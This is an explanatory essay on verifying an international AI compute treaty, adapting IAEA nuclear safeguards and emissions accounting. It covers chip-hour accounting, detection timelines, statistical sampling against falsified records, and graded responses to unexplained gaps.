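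The last rule concerns secrecy. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use and looks for AI equivalents. One is a hardware inventory report, in which a developer or data-center operator would list its chips, processors, memory and networking equipment. Only the authority would see it. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve for now because no central body can demand the reports. She considers voluntary reporting more realistic, but it would let developers leave out the information a treaty needs.

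Developers and site operators could each send their records to such a body, which could match them and publish only the totals. It would not need to read records that should be identical, because it could compare their cryptographic hashes, which Baker and colleagues mention. These are short codes calculated from a file, and they change if anyone alters the file. If a developer gives the same job log to a cloud company and to an inspector, the two hashes should match. This wouldn't work for comparing a meter reading with a declaration, because two independent measurements are never identical, so someone has to see both numbers. For sensitive process steps, nuclear agreements let a country ask for a special balance area, where inspectors can measure what goes in and out without learning what happens inside. A cluster with a secret model could have the same arrangement.

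### Compute leaves nothing to weigh

The comparison with emissions is flawed because a chip-hour does not persist after it is used. Carbon is conserved, so an inventory compiler can trace it from the mine to the chimney. Nuclear material also persists, so inspectors can return and measure it again.

An inspector can add up chip-hours and electricity use. Each chip must have spent every one of the year's 8,760 hours active, idle, broken or in storage, and a utility's meter can confirm the electricity use independently of the data center's own meters. These checks limit how much computing could have taken place, but they don't show what it was for. A laboratory can retest a stored coal sample, but an inspector cannot reconstruct unrecorded work from the chips a year later, so developers would have to save job logs and intermediate versions of their models.

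Another difference is that burning a tonne of carbon completely always gives the same amount of CO2, while a chip-hour can yield very different amounts of useful work. Baker and colleagues put chip utilization anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task. The range is narrower for training, and they note that developers already commonly reach about 50 percent. If inspectors assume that figure, secret efficiency improvements could at most double a developer's output. Baker and colleagues also propose helping honest developers with slower software reach the assumed level, perhaps with compensation, so that they don't fail the check.

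Compute is hard to account for, but the other things AI developers need are even harder. Training data and algorithms take up almost no physical space, and water and electricity have many other uses. Baker and colleagues regard compute as the most suitable resource to account for because AI chips are specialized and large clusters are hard to conceal. The difficulty is a good reason not to expect compute accounts to be as accurate as a carbon balance, but it isn't a reason to give up on them.

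### Yearly accounts are too slow

An annual account comes too late to stop a training run that takes weeks. The IAEA faces a similar problem and bases the timing of its checks on how long a country would need to turn material into parts for a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low enriched uranium.

The equivalent for compute is the time needed to complete a forbidden run. At 40 percent utilization, 10,000 chips would take 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, 50,000 would take 58 days, and all 900,000 at the reporting sites would take just over three days.

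Monthly reports would often come too late. Reports of changes in nuclear operators' stocks must reach the IAEA within 30 days after the end of the month. If a compute treaty copied this deadline, a developer could start a run on 50,000 chips on 1 March and finish it around 27 April, before the March report was due on 30 April.

Some nuclear plants also submit daily data to a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors arrive at random with little notice to check the data. Data centers could do this more easily than fuel plants, because their meters are already electronic. But according to Baker and colleagues, making a check several times faster usually raises its cost by about the same factor, and saving a few hours helps little if governments then take days to discuss the result. A sensible arrangement might be daily data from the largest clusters, quarterly accounts for other sites and a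 yearly national account. If a developer could finish a run in three days, even daily data would leave little time to respond, so the treaty would also have to require approval in advance.

Late detection still has some value, since the risk of discovery can deter a violation. It is less useful for AI than for plutonium, because inspectors may be able to recover stolen plutonium but cannot be sure of finding every copy of a trained model.

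### Deliberate false reports

Most gaps in emissions accounts come from differing definitions, missing data and honest mistakes. But a party to a compute treaty might falsify its records, and it would know the tolerance for discrepancies.

The IAEA distinguishes two forms of concealment. In the first, someone keeps honest records and hopes that the measurement error will hide the missing amount. Reducing the standard error counters this. In the second, someone falsifies the records so that the books balance. Accounting can't reveal this because the false figures agree with each other, so inspectors have to make their own measurements and compare them with the operator's.

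They do not have to measure everything. The IAEA calculates the number of items to check as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of items on the operator's list, D is the number that would have to be false for a significant violation, and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. The invented country's reporting sites have 112,500 servers with eight chips each. A run that took a whole year would need about 9,900 chips, or 1,238 servers. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them,

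n = 112,500 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,238)) ≈ 272 servers.

That is little work for a whole country, but the formula assumes that inspectors choose the servers at random and recognize every false entry. It also does not cover servers missing from the list, so the chip account has to come from another source.

Governments may be the larger problem. An EU government can have a reason to catch plants that underreport, because the missing emissions may count against its national target. Under a compute treaty, a government might want its developers to exceed the cap, and it could influence the chip total, the meters and the declarations all at once. At least one set of figures, such as chip designers' shipping records or other countries' trade data, should therefore come from outside the country.

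Krawec credits the nuclear system's success to this kind of overlap. The IAEA compares what a country reports with what inspectors find and with other information, such as news reports and satellite images. Staff are another source of information. Baker and colleagues point out that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, many of whom could notice that a declaration was wrong. But Baker and colleagues are unsure whether a determined government could keep those employees silent.

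Deliberate deception weakens the comparison with emissions more than the other two objections do. The methods for explaining gaps that arise without deception carry over well to AI compute, but nuclear inspections are the better model for gaps that deception causes.

### Responding to an unexplained gap

A gap does not prove a violation, so a treaty needs options between ignoring the gap and punishing the country. Baker and colleagues list five responses of increasing severity. The invented country's residual of 200 million chip-hours shows how they might work.

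The authority would first ask for clarification. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission for this, where experts from each side can settle misunderstandings early. Suppose the authority breaks the residual down by site and finds 130 million chip-hours at one 50,000-chip site and 70 million spread over the other 17. The operator of the first site explains that a university forgot to declare 100 million chip-hours of climate modeling, and the university's records confirm it. That leaves 30 million chip-hours unexplained at the site, almost four times the standard error.

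The authority could then investigate that site more closely, with more frequent sampling and additional staff interviews. Nuclear inspectors often respond to an unclear result by having the operator count everything again. Such investigations take up the operator's time and money, which gives it a reason to keep better records.

The 70 million at the other sites is just enough for one run, but it would be easy to overlook because it averages only about 4 million per site. If errors at the sites are independent, a total this large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time, so the authority should also find out whether the same developer rented chips at many of these sites.

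If doubts remain, inspectors could ask for more intrusive access. Automatic tests that normally return only yes or no could reveal more detail, and as a last resort inspectors could read the developer's code, which would compromise its confidentiality.

In extreme cases, the authority could demand a precautionary pause, in which the operator switches off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, two weeks without a 50,000-chip site would cost about $34 million. A pause would stop a run in progress on declared chips but would not affect a finished model or a hidden site.

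The last option, meant for a country with many small gaps that are each inconclusive, is a partial penalty or one that applies only with some probability. An annual gap of 30 million chip-hours would add up to a full run within three years. This option would penalize some countries for nothing worse than bad bookkeeping, but without the penalty, a country could use the tolerance as an extra allowance.
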